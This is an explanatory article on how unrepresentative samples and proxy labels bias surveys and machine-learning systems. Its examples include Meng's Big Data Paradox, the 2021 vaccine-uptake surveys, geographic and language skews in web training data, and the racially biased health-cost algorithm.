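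Suppose 250,000 people out of 250 million answer a yes-or-no question, so that f is 0.001 and the square root is 31.6. With a correlation of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the error is 0.005 × 31.6 × 0.5 = 0.079, or 7.9 percentage points. The typical error of a random sample of n people is σ/√n, which reaches 7.9 points when n is 40. The 250,000 answers therefore estimate the average about as accurately as 40 answers from people drawn at random. The usual margin of error for a sample of 250,000 would be 0.2 points either way, so an analyst who relied on it would be very confident in an estimate that was off by 7.9 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

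When such a small fraction of the population takes part, a correlation of 0.005 reflects a considerable difference in behaviour. In the example, about 116 of every 100,000 people whose answer is "yes" take part, compared with 84 of every 100,000 whose answer is "no", so the "yes" group is 38% more likely to respond. A correlation of this size is realistic, since Meng estimated one of about −0.005 for Trump voters in a large survey before the 2016 election. Random sampling from a population of 250 million keeps the correlation to around 0.00006.

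Collecting more data of the same kind may not reduce the error at all. If four times as many people answered but the "yes" group was still 38% more likely to answer, the error would remain 7.9 points, because the correlation would roughly double as the square root halved.

The formula cannot be used to correct a dataset with that dataset alone. Everyone in the data has R equal to 1, so the data contain no direct information about how inclusion relates to Y. To work that out, someone has to get the true average from another source, such as an election result. Developers who train on whatever data they can find rarely have such a benchmark.

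### The vaccination surveys of 2021

During the American COVID-19 vaccination campaign, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted first doses while several surveys asked people whether they had received one. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues, 2021) compared three of these surveys with the CDC's count.

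| Survey | Answers | How it reached people | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | Invitations to active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 every two weeks | Texts and emails to households whose details the Census Bureau had | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | A standing panel that Ipsos recruited by post | 4.2 points |

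The Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021) reports that the Facebook survey put vaccine uptake at 70% by the end of May, when the CDC's figure was 53%. Bradley and colleagues calculate that the survey's 250,000 weekly responses in April estimated uptake about as accurately as a random sample of fewer than 10 people would have. The CDC's figure may also have been wrong, but even if it was off by 5%, the Facebook survey's error in May would have been at least 14 percentage points.

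Education explains part of the error. People with no more than a high school education made up 39% of American adults but only 21% of the Facebook survey's answers in March, even after its operators had weighted the answers by age and gender, and these people were less likely to be vaccinated. But if we apply the Household Pulse's vaccination rates for each level of education to both sets of proportions, the averages differ by only about three points, while the Facebook survey was already off by more than ten. The Household Pulse weighted its answers by education and race, and it still overestimated uptake by more than ten points in late May. Apparently, people who answered differed from people of the same education and race who did not.

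Ipsos had given tablets and internet access to panel members who lacked them. Only 21 respondents in one wave belonged to this group, but leaving them out would have raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a percentage point. Two of three other small and medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked missed the CDC's figure, so the Ipsos survey's success does not mean that small surveys are generally better.

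In *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021), the Facebook survey's designers accepted that it overestimated vaccination but argued that they had built it to detect changes and compare places, which a biased survey can do if its bias stays about the same. On 27 March the survey ranked the states poorly by vaccination rate, but few people were yet eligible and the rates hardly differed between states. By early May the rank correlation with the CDC's figures had reached 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. A random sample of 10 people could not include someone from every state, and Reinhart and Tibshirani's simulations found that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people in March, and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer, to rank the states as well as the survey did.

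Bradley and colleagues also found that the rankings had improved by May, so the two sides largely agree about the facts. But the Facebook survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so it exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. The survey was good for deciding which states most needed help but bad for judging how close the country was to herd immunity.

Later research found similar errors elsewhere. In India, a Facebook-based survey with a median of 25,000 respondents had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for a designed survey of 2,700, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2024). *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (2025) compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates. The median error was 9.8 points, and 24 of the surveys significantly overestimated vaccination.

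### When a skewed sample does no harm

A sample with the wrong mix of people can distort an average for the whole population but still support accurate predictions for each group. Suppose 10% of young people and 40% of old people have an illness, and half the population is old, so 25% have it overall. A sample of 900 young and 100 old people will show about 13%. A model given each person's age can still correctly estimate the risk as about 10% for the young and 40% for the old. The skew only makes the model less precise about the old. Its estimate for them will typically be off by 5 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the young.

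For this to work, the data must include old people. Without them, the model would still return a number for a 75-year-old, but by extending a pattern it had learned from younger people. The model must also be able to take age into account. If nobody had recorded age, it would predict a risk of 13% for everyone, and a model too simple to treat the ages differently would predict about the same.

The relation between inputs and labels must be the same in the sample as in the target population. It may differ because the model is moved to another country, because years pass, or because of how people got into the data. Imagine that 60% of 50-year-old graduates are vaccinated, and that vaccinated graduates are twice as likely to answer a survey as unvaccinated ones. Among those who answer, 75% will be vaccinated, so a model trained on the answers will predict a 75% chance of vaccination for every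 50-year-old graduate. Balancing the sample by age and education would not correct this, because the distortion exists within each age and level of education. A skewed sample is therefore much safer when selection depends only on the model's inputs than when it also depends on the label.

*Predictive Representativity* (Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues, 2025) recounts a similar argument among epidemiologists about studies of what causes disease. Kenneth Rothman and others held that such studies should not aim for representative samples, because their conclusions depend on understanding a mechanism and ruling out other explanations. Critics answered that a skewed group of volunteers can distort the association researchers want to measure. UK Biobank, a large British health study, had a participation rate of only 5.5%. Both positions are reasonable, and which one applies to a dataset depends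 on why people are missing from it.

A sample that matches the population's proportions can still lead to poor predictions. Morales-Forero and colleagues trained five image-recognition models on a widely used collection of skin photographs from Austria and Australia. About 5% of the photographs show darker skin, which may well be close to the share among patients there. They then tested the models on 167 images from Bogotá. All five models detected a smaller share of the malignant growths on darker skin than on lighter skin. With so few images, the size of the gap is uncertain. However, differences between Bogotá's clinics and the original ones cannot easily explain the gap, because the lighter-skinned patients in the test also came from Bogotá.

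A skewed test set is usually harmful, even when a skewed training set is not. A model's error rate is an average, so Meng's formula applies to it, with Y equal to 1 for each person the model gets wrong. Suppose a model errs on 5% of ordinary photographs and 40% of hard-to-label ones, which make up a tenth of the total. Its true error rate is 8.5%, but if the developers removed the hard photographs during cleaning, they will measure 5%.

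### Drawing training data by a known design

A statistical office that wants to use machine learning for official figures can apply Neyman's idea to the training data. Zhang, Tam and colleagues (2026) work out what this requires in *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning*. The office starts with a list of everyone in the population and the model's inputs for each person. It draws a sample from the list, giving each person a known chance of selection, and records the outcome for everyone sampled. Then it splits the sample into training and test sets, again with known chances.

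Zhang and colleagues call training *representative* if a person's expected prediction is the same whether that person is in the test set or outside the sample. In their smallest example, the office draws two people at random from a population of four, trains a model on one and tests it on the other. Whether Ann is the test person or outside the sample, the model has learned from one of the other three people, each equally likely. The errors in testing are therefore a fair guide to the errors for people outside the sample, which the office cannot observe.

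The office can then use the test errors to correct the model. It repeats the random division, averages the resulting predictions and subtracts the average test error. If the model predicts an average of 55% for the test group but only 50% of the group have the outcome, the office lowers every prediction by 5 points. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error in the predicted total for everyone outside the sample then averages zero over all the samples the office might have drawn. This holds for any learning algorithm, even if the model it produces describes the world badly. If some people were more likely to be selected than others, the office has to weight the errors to account for that.

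The guarantee applies only to the total, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a similar one is possible for individuals. If a model's estimates are 10 points too high for half the population and 10 points too low for the other half, the average error is zero, so the correction leaves them unchanged. The method also assumes that everyone in the sample answers. A developer who collects pictures from the web can't use it, because nobody knows the chance that a given person's photograph will appear there.

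Such a developer can still draw the test set properly. Zhang and colleagues note that if a model was trained on other data, a probability sample from the target population is enough to correct its predicted total without bias. The same sample can reveal disparities between groups if it includes enough people from each. With 500 people per group, an error rate of 10% has a margin of error of less than three percentage points.

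## Finding out who is missing from image, text and medical datasets

A statistical office that draws its training data from a population register knows whom it left out. Most developers have only a finished dataset, often millions of pictures or web pages that somebody else collected. To find out who is missing, they choose a *reference population*, estimate each group's share of the dataset, and compare it with the group's share of the reference population. Estimating the shares in the dataset is often the hardest part, because few pictures include the location where they were taken and few web pages list an author.

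### Comparing a dataset with a population

Training data should be compared with the population the system is meant to serve. In *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs*, Gondara, Arbour and colleagues (2025) describe language software that reads pathology reports at British Columbia's cancer registry. They advise comparing the training data and the population by sex, age, ethnicity, other illnesses, smoking and anything else known to matter for the task.

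*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made such comparisons for test sets that researchers use to look for bias in language models. One of these, BOLD, contains 23,679 sentence openings from English Wikipedia. A model completes each sentence, and software scores the result for qualities such as toxicity. The survey compared BOLD's prompts about race with US population figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The last two columns below are calculated from the survey's shares.

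| Group | Share of BOLD's race prompts | Share of reference population | Ratio | Contribution to divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 63.2% | 57.8% | 1.09 | 0.056 |
| Hispanic | 1.3% | 18.7% | 0.07 | −0.035 |
| Everyone else | 35.5% | 23.5% | 1.51 | 0.146 |

The ratio of a group's share of the dataset to its share of the population is the easiest figure to interpret. Hispanic people appear in BOLD at 7% of the rate their share of the population would imply. A difference in percentage points can mislead for small groups, because a group that makes up 1% of the population can be missing entirely and still be only one point off.

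To summarise all the groups in one number, the survey uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

D = Σ p_g × ln(p_g / q_g)

Here p_g is a group's share of the dataset and q_g its share of the reference population. D is zero if the shares match and grows as they move apart. The three rows above add up to about 0.17, but the survey's figure, which keeps the remaining groups separate, is 0.39. Merging groups can lower the divergence but never raise it, so a dataset tends to look more representative if the auditor uses coarser categories.

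A worse flaw for finding missing people is that the formula weights each group by its share of the dataset, so an absent group contributes nothing to the divergence. A dataset with no Hispanic people and everyone else in the right proportions would have a divergence of 0.21, which is better than BOLD's. Swapping p and q corrects this. BOLD's Hispanic row then contributes 0.50, and the divergence becomes infinite if any group is missing. Auditors can also avoid the problem by publishing the ratios.

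A large divergence can result from a dataset's purpose or from how auditors sort its contents, rather than from a fault in the dataset. WinoBias, a test of whether models link occupations to one sex, uses 40 occupations equally often to test each one fairly, so its divergence from the American workforce is 0.16. HolisticBias, which tests models with hundreds of descriptions of people, has a divergence of 0.93 on race. Nearly all of that comes from the auditors' sorting, which put 37.3% of the race descriptions under "Other", a category with 2.1% of the population.

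The race section of the BOLD test set has 7,657 prompts, but only about 100 concern Hispanic people, too few to measure precisely how often a model responds to them with toxic text. If a model did so for 10 of those prompts, its true rate of toxic responses could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. A test set with the same gaps as the training data is also unlikely to reveal those gaps.

Test sets can also favour one country in less obvious ways, such as through spelling and date formats. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, searched 11 popular English-language tests for spellings, dates, times and units of measurement that differ between countries. Between 62% and 94% of those they found were in American form. They then checked how DROP, a reading test, scores correct answers written in another style. Its exact-match scorer gave full marks to every answer in the original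 style, but to only a third of the same answers when the spelling, date or time format was changed. The sample was small, and the true drop could be between 36 and 92 percentage points, but even a 36-point drop would mean that models lose marks for writing as many of their users do.

### Which countries the pictures show

In *No Classification without Representation* (2017), Shankar, Halpern and colleagues used web addresses and accompanying text to work out which countries the pictures in two widely used datasets came from. About 45% of the ImageNet pictures they could place came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. In Open Images, a Google collection of 9 million pictures, the shares were 32% for the United States, 1% for China and 2% for India.

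Only about 2 million of the roughly 9 million Open Images pictures could be matched to a country, and 32% of those were American. If none of the other 7 million were American, the true American share would be 7%, and if all of them were, it would be 85%. The true share is probably much closer to 32%, but that assumes the unmatched pictures resemble the rest. An audit should state what proportion of the data it could classify, because the smaller that proportion is, the more the estimate depends on this assumption.

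Later datasets are far larger and come with captions. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) studied three of them, including Re-LAION, a cleaned version of the data behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. They chose 20 common subjects, such as houses, roads and flags, and used a language model to find place names in the captions. A program then looked up possible matches in a geographical database, and the model chose the country from these, since a name like "Cambridge" could refer to a place in England or Massachusetts. On 5,000 captions the researchers had labelled by hand, this method found 93% of the locations, compared with 28% for simple word matching.

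The United States, Britain and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the English captions with a known location. Africa, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, accounted for 3.8%, and South America for 1.8%. More than half of all captions named no place. In Re-LAION, 83% of kitchen captions gave no location, compared with 20% of flag captions, so the audit's geographic results cover a much larger share of the flag captions.

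The choice of method can also change which country comes first. Nayeem and Rafiei matched captions against a list of country names, nationalities and cities. In CC12M, which Basu and colleagues had also studied, this put Iceland first with 10.24% and the United States second with 9.99%. Basu and colleagues had found the United States and Britain at the top. The two teams used different methods and sampled different captions, so neither ranking refutes the other. For the same reason, the difference between ImageNet's 45% for the United States and the 14% to 21% that Nayeem and Rafiei found in four other collections is not evidence of progress.

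Both audits found that countries with larger economies tend to have more pictures, with rank correlations of about 0.8. Population is a much weaker predictor. Neither is an ideal reference for pictures of beaches, since some populous countries have no coast. For eight subjects, Basu and colleagues compared the pictures with real-world counts, such as the number of hotels in each country. On average, about a third of countries had less than two-thirds of the share of pictures that these counts implied. Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often among them.

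The mix of countries in a dataset changes with the language of its captions. South America's share was 1.8% in Re-LAION's English captions and 26.4% in its Spanish ones. In a collection drawn from Wikipedia, Nayeem and Rafiei found that the US share was 20.0% in English but 8.5% in a mix of French, German, Spanish and Japanese. The world's ten largest economies still made up more than half of that mix. Adding languages spoken mainly in rich countries will therefore do little to improve the representation of poor ones.

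Counts by country also hide differences within each country. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday things in 264 homes across 54 countries that also lists each household's income. They tested five commercial image-recognition services and one model trained on public data. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for homes with incomes above $3,500 a month. Several services identified a bar of soap in a Nepalese home as food.

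Some of that gap may come from how the test was done. Everyone who judged the answers lived in the United States, and Dollar Street sometimes labels things by their use, so "refrigerator" can mean a pot that keeps food cool. But the researchers also found that ImageNet and two similar datasets had few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia, and noted that most image datasets start from a list of English words. Searching for "wedding" in Hindi brings up different pictures than searching in English. Basu and colleagues cite later work showing that CLIP, a model OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned web pictures, also does worse as household income falls, so larger collections alone have not closed the gap.

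### From web pages to a training mix

Most large language models start from web text, much of it from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that regularly copies and publishes billions of pages. Developers sort the pages by language, filter them, and decide how much of each source to use, and every step can leave people out.

According to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026), English accounted for about 41% of the pages in July 2026, Persian for 0.70% and Arabic for 0.65%. *Chitrakshara* (2026) puts Hindi at about 0.2% and all Indian languages together at around 1%. *M-GATE* (2026) puts Tagalog at 0.010%, although about 80 million people speak it. Czech has roughly an eighth as many speakers as Tagalog but accounts for 1.15% of the pages, more than a hundred times Tagalog's share.

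Filipinos are less absent than this suggests, because they write much of their web content in English. Language shares indicate which languages a model will learn well, but neither they nor the size of a collection reliably show whose lives the text covers. The largest Persian collection in the survey has 72.9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but web text of this kind includes little from medical notes, contracts or private conversation.

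Each language's share is uncertain because software assigns the languages. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to label web text in 109 languages and used it to test eight language detectors. Detectors that do well on clean text often did badly on web pages. For many smaller languages, developers train detectors mostly on religious texts, and at least one popular detector then favours religious pages when used to search the web. The test also has a coverage error, as Ortiz Suarez and colleagues acknowledge, because the volunteers saw only pages that an existing detector had picked out.

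In a small language, a few publishers can supply much of the text in a dataset. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) counted state media articles in FineWeb-2, a multilingual collection built from Common Crawl. They made up 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur and 8.3% in Turkmen, mostly from outlets under government control, but only 0.2% in Chinese. A model trained on the Uyghur pages learns the language partly from a government's account of events.

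Common Crawl has tried to broaden its coverage by adding non-English sites where its crawler can start. Vaughan, an engineer there, reported that 67 volunteers had contributed more than 4,700 addresses of such sites. That is a small addition to billions of pages, though each address can lead the crawler to many others.

Filtering removes further pages. In 2019 Google researchers built C4, a collection of English web text, and deleted every page that contained any word from a list of about 400 "bad words". In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues reconstructed what the list had removed. Using software that infers dialect from word choice, they estimated that it had deleted 42% of pages in African American English, 32% in Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% in White-aligned English. Pages that mentioned sexual minorities were also especially likely to be deleted.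 In a sample of deleted pages, only about 31% fell into groups with largely sexual content, while others dealt with medicine, law or politics.

Software that identifies dialects makes mistakes, but its errors would have to be very large to produce a sevenfold difference. Some later collections, such as FineWeb, an English collection from 2024, avoid this problem by filtering out adult sites by address instead of deleting every page that contains a listed word.

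Other filters try to keep good writing. For GPT-3, its 2020 language model, OpenAI trained a classifier to separate ordinary web pages from Wikipedia, books and pages recommended by Reddit users, then kept mostly web pages that resembled those sources. Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. It gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not correlate with the factual reliability of news sites or with whether books had won literary prizes. The filter therefore selected a style of writing that was more common among pupils from wealthier places.

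Newer filters use different examples of good writing. FineWeb-Edu used a classifier trained on a language model's ratings of pages' educational value, and kept about 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. The school newspaper result may not carry over to this filter, but the same test would show whether it does.

Finally, developers decide how often to use each source. Wikipedia made up about 0.6% of the tokens collected for GPT-3 but 3% of those used in training, because the developers repeated it. An audit of the collected files would not have shown this fivefold increase. Language shares have shifted too. Meta reported in 2024 that 8% of Llama 3's training mix was multilingual text, while the developers of Apertus, a Swiss model released in 2025, put its non-English share at about 40%.

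### Websites that turn crawlers away

Website owners can also ask crawlers to skip certain pages by listing them in a file called robots.txt, although a crawler can ignore it. Common Crawl obeys these files and notes that, as a result, highly ranked sites tend to be underrepresented in its data.

Since 2023, many website owners have used robots.txt files to ask AI companies' crawlers not to collect their pages. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined about 14,000 sites that had supplied text to C4 and two other collections. Within a year, new restrictions covered about 5% of all the text in C4 and 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began to block AI crawlers by default for new customers.

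Reputable news sites are more likely than misinformation sites to block AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60% of reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. At those rates, if 20% of the pages in a news collection came from misinformation sites, removing every site that bars a crawler would raise that share to 36%.

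Actual collections have probably changed less, because many sites bar only some crawlers, old copies remain in circulation, and AI companies pay some publishers for their articles. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with and without the sites that had opted out. Leaving those sites out hardly affected the models' general knowledge, but they did worse on biomedical questions when the researchers also excluded major publishers. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2026) report that owners are still withdrawing permission, most often for the better and more heavily used sources.

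### Where the patients live

Medical data come from hospitals that have digitised their records and have staff who can prepare them for research. In *Geographic Distribution of US Cohorts Used to Train Deep Learning Algorithms*, Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020) reviewed studies from 2015 to 2019 that trained models to diagnose patients from images and similar data. Of the 56 studies with American patients they could trace to particular places, 40 (71%) used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York. Thirty-four states supplied no patients.

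About a fifth of Americans live in those three states. Dividing 71% by a fifth would overstate the imbalance, because the 71% counts studies, and one study can draw on several states and any number of patients. The absence of 34 states is clearer evidence that people are missing. Their residents may differ from Californians in diet, work, distance from a hospital and the age of the scanners used to examine them, and researchers cannot tell from a study without them whether those differences matter.

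Clinical AI datasets are also unevenly distributed between countries. *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities* (Celi, Cellini and colleagues, 2022) classified more than 7,000 clinical AI papers from 2019. The United States supplied 40.8% of the datasets, nearly ten times its share of the world's population, and China supplied 13.7%.

Newer public collections include patients from more countries. VinDr-CXR, for example, contains 18,000 chest X-rays from two Vietnamese hospitals. It is hard to tell how much products have benefited, because their public documents often leave out who was studied. Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024) reviewed these documents for 692 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised up to 2023. The documents gave the race or ethnicity of the patients studied for only 3.6% of the devices, and their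 ages for fewer than a fifth.

### The people who rate a chat model's answers

A language model trained on web text continues whatever text it receives. To turn it into a helpful assistant, developers have a small number of people compare its answers, then train it to produce the kind they prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes about 40 contractors whose judgements shaped OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35.

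People from countries with little presence in the web text judged many of the answers, but the model did not necessarily learn Filipino or Bangladeshi preferences. OpenAI wrote the instructions, chose contractors partly for their agreement with its own researchers, and gave them material that was more than 96% English. A table of nationalities would not show any of this, so an audit of raters also has to cover their instructions and selection.

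Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited a broader group for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, which records ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries, along with their backgrounds. Developers can use it to check whose preferences a model reflects, but they are not required to.

Ordinary users also rate models on the website Chatbot Arena, where they vote between two anonymous answers, and the votes produce a public ranking. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from the site and found that 76.3% were in English, which by its figures is the language of 25.9% of internet users. Only one was in Arabic, compared with about 31 if the sample had matched Arabic's share of internet users. The sample comes from a 2023 collection, so today's voters may differ.

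Some developers have replaced part of this human work with AI raters. In a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model judges which of two answers is less harmful according to written principles. An auditor then needs to know who wrote the principles and whose judgements the rating model learned from.

### What developers no longer publish

Most of the counts above come from open datasets, because outsiders cannot inspect the data behind the leading commercial models. OpenAI published a table of GPT-3's data sources and their weights in 2020, but in its 2023 report on GPT-4 it gave no details of how it built the dataset, citing competition and safety.

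Disclosure has since become rarer. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores major developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the index added companies and changed its questions. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, so a commercial developer can disclose much more than the average. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes the full training data of its OLMo models.

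Even open datasets rarely come with the information an auditor needs. Nayeem and Rafiei read the documentation of 16 text and image collections. All 16 explained where the content came from, but none gave a checkable description of the users or settings the results were meant to represent. Nine mentioned the people who labelled the data, but none recorded those people's characteristics alongside their labels.

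Outsiders can still test how well a closed model works for a particular group. If it works badly, they cannot tell whether the crawler never reached that group's writing, a filter deleted it, or raters gave it low scores. Each of these problems would need a different fix.

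## Choosing what to predict when the truth was not recorded

A dataset can include every group in the right proportions and still produce a misleading model, because its labels may record something other than what the developer wants to predict. Most labels come from institutions' records of their own actions. Insurers log payments, doctors enter diagnoses and police officers file arrests. A developer who wants to predict illness or crime uses these actions as a proxy.

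Call the fact of interest Y* and the recorded label Y. If the files contain no false entries, then in any group *g*

P(Y = 1) = d_g × P(Y* = 1)

where d_g, the detection rate, is the share of true cases that somebody recorded. Suppose 20% of people in each of two groups have diabetes, and doctors have diagnosed 80% of the cases in group A but only 60% in group B. The labels will show diabetes in 16% of A and 12% of B, and a model trained on them will rate B as the healthier group. Collecting every medical record in the country would not help, because the records themselves contain the error. Testing the model on new records would not expose it either, since its predictions would match those records in both groups. If doctors had diagnosed 80% of cases in each group, the scores would be too low for everyone but would not favour either group.

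*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a real model of this kind, which predicts whether a doctor has diagnosed a patient with diabetes. It underestimates diabetes risk for all groups, most severely for black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, trained models on a nationally representative survey of medical spending, but the models still reproduced the racial bias in spending. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, found in experiments that biased labels can matter more than under-representation.

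### A health programme that predicted costs

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so they use algorithms to find candidates. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used commercial algorithm at a large academic hospital. They obtained its scores for primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, and the patients' medical records and costs. The main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as black and 43,539 who identified as white. A score above the 97th percentile put a patient forward for the programme automatically, and one above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

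At the 97th percentile of scores, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

The algorithm did not use race. Its developer had trained it to predict each patient's total medical costs in the coming year, and it did this about equally well for black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles, such as transport, competing demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat black patients.

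To estimate how many places black patients lost because of this, the researchers simulated a programme without the gap. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of patients above the 97th percentile who were black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better algorithm would not necessarily achieve this, because the swaps relied on illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm knows in advance.

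The researchers also trained three models that differed only in the label they predicted. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
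| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each label produces a group of patients that is fairly expensive and fairly ill, so any label would have looked reasonable to a developer who checked only overall performance. But the share of black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

Doctors made the final decision for most patients, but they did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

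When the researchers contacted the developer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients. At equal scores, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the developer then kept the data, inputs and training process but changed the label to an index that combined health with cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This was a first trial on past data, and they planned to develop it into a new version of the product.

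### Comparing groups at equal scores

Other auditors can copy the researchers' main test. They need an outcome that is closer to the truth than the label, and they need it for people whom the system has already scored. They sort these people into narrow bands by score and compare the groups' average outcomes within each band. With R for the score and H for the better outcome, the system passes if, at every score r,

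E[H | R = r, group A] = E[H | R = r, group B]

The bands have to be narrow because, within a wide band, one group's members may cluster at the bottom and the other's at the top. Results for small groups also need a margin of error, as in any audit.

The result depends on the choice of H. An auditor who used cost would have passed the hospital algorithm, because black and white patients with equal scores had nearly the same costs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost for the same reason. The better outcome can also be a proxy. Obermeyer and colleagues counted illnesses from diagnosis codes, and people who see doctors less often have fewer chances to get a diagnosis. If black patients were underdiagnosed, the true gap was larger than the one the study measured. The study's laboratory results help because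 they do not depend on a doctor's opinion, although somebody still has to order the test.

The programme was meant to help the patients who would benefit most from extra care, and its managers assumed that these were the sickest. Even a perfect measure of illness would not have measured that benefit directly. Testing the assumption would take an experiment that compared similar patients with and without the extra care.

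### Arrests as a measure of crime

Courts in the United States use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial. The scores are meant to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, but their developers train them on arrests or convictions. Police never learn of many crimes and make no arrest for many others. The crimes that enter the records also depend partly on where officers patrol.

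The evidence that detection differs by race is strongest for minor offences. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as black Americans to use or sell drugs, although black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. Self-reports may be inaccurate, but researchers have measured speeding directly. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses location data from 222,838 Florida drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft. *Rideshare data reveal discriminatory policing for speeding in Florida* (Beckwith) reports that Lyft's app recorded their speed every ten seconds, and that the researchers matched these records with the state's speeding tickets. Drivers from racial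 and ethnic minorities were 24% to 33% more likely to get a ticket than white drivers travelling at the same speed.

For violent crime, the gap can run the other way, with police more likely to make an arrest when the offender is white. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) analysed almost 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each had one offender and one victim, and police had recorded both as black or white. Police made an arrest in 56% of the cases with a white offender and 42% of those with a black offender. The difference was largest for aggravated assault (62% against 44%) and robbery (36% against 19%), and small for murder (73% against 67%) and rape (27% against 25%).

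Much of this gap comes from differences between areas. In Memphis, where 89% of the recorded offenders were black, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults. In and around Nashville, where 57% were black, the figure was 54%. Within each area, the arrest rates for black and white offenders were similar. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into some crimes against black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. The data are not enough to determine which explanation is right, and they exclude unreported crimes.

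Arrests therefore overstate some groups' share of offending for some crimes and understate it for others. They also distort comparisons between types of offender. Only about a quarter of recorded rapes led to an arrest, so a score trained on arrests will tend to underestimate the risk from sex offenders of any race.

Adding more inputs can make such a score worse. Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, half the people with a criminal record commit an average of one offence a year and half commit three. Police catch 40% of offences in the first neighbourhood and 20% in the second. If offences occur at random times, people with exactly one arrest last year will commit an average of 2.1 offences next year in the first neighbourhood and 2.3 in the second, because one arrest is a sign of more offending where police catch fewer offences. But the first group will average 0.86 arrests per person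 and the second 0.47. A model given the neighbourhood as an input will therefore predict arrests better but wrongly rank the first group's offending higher.

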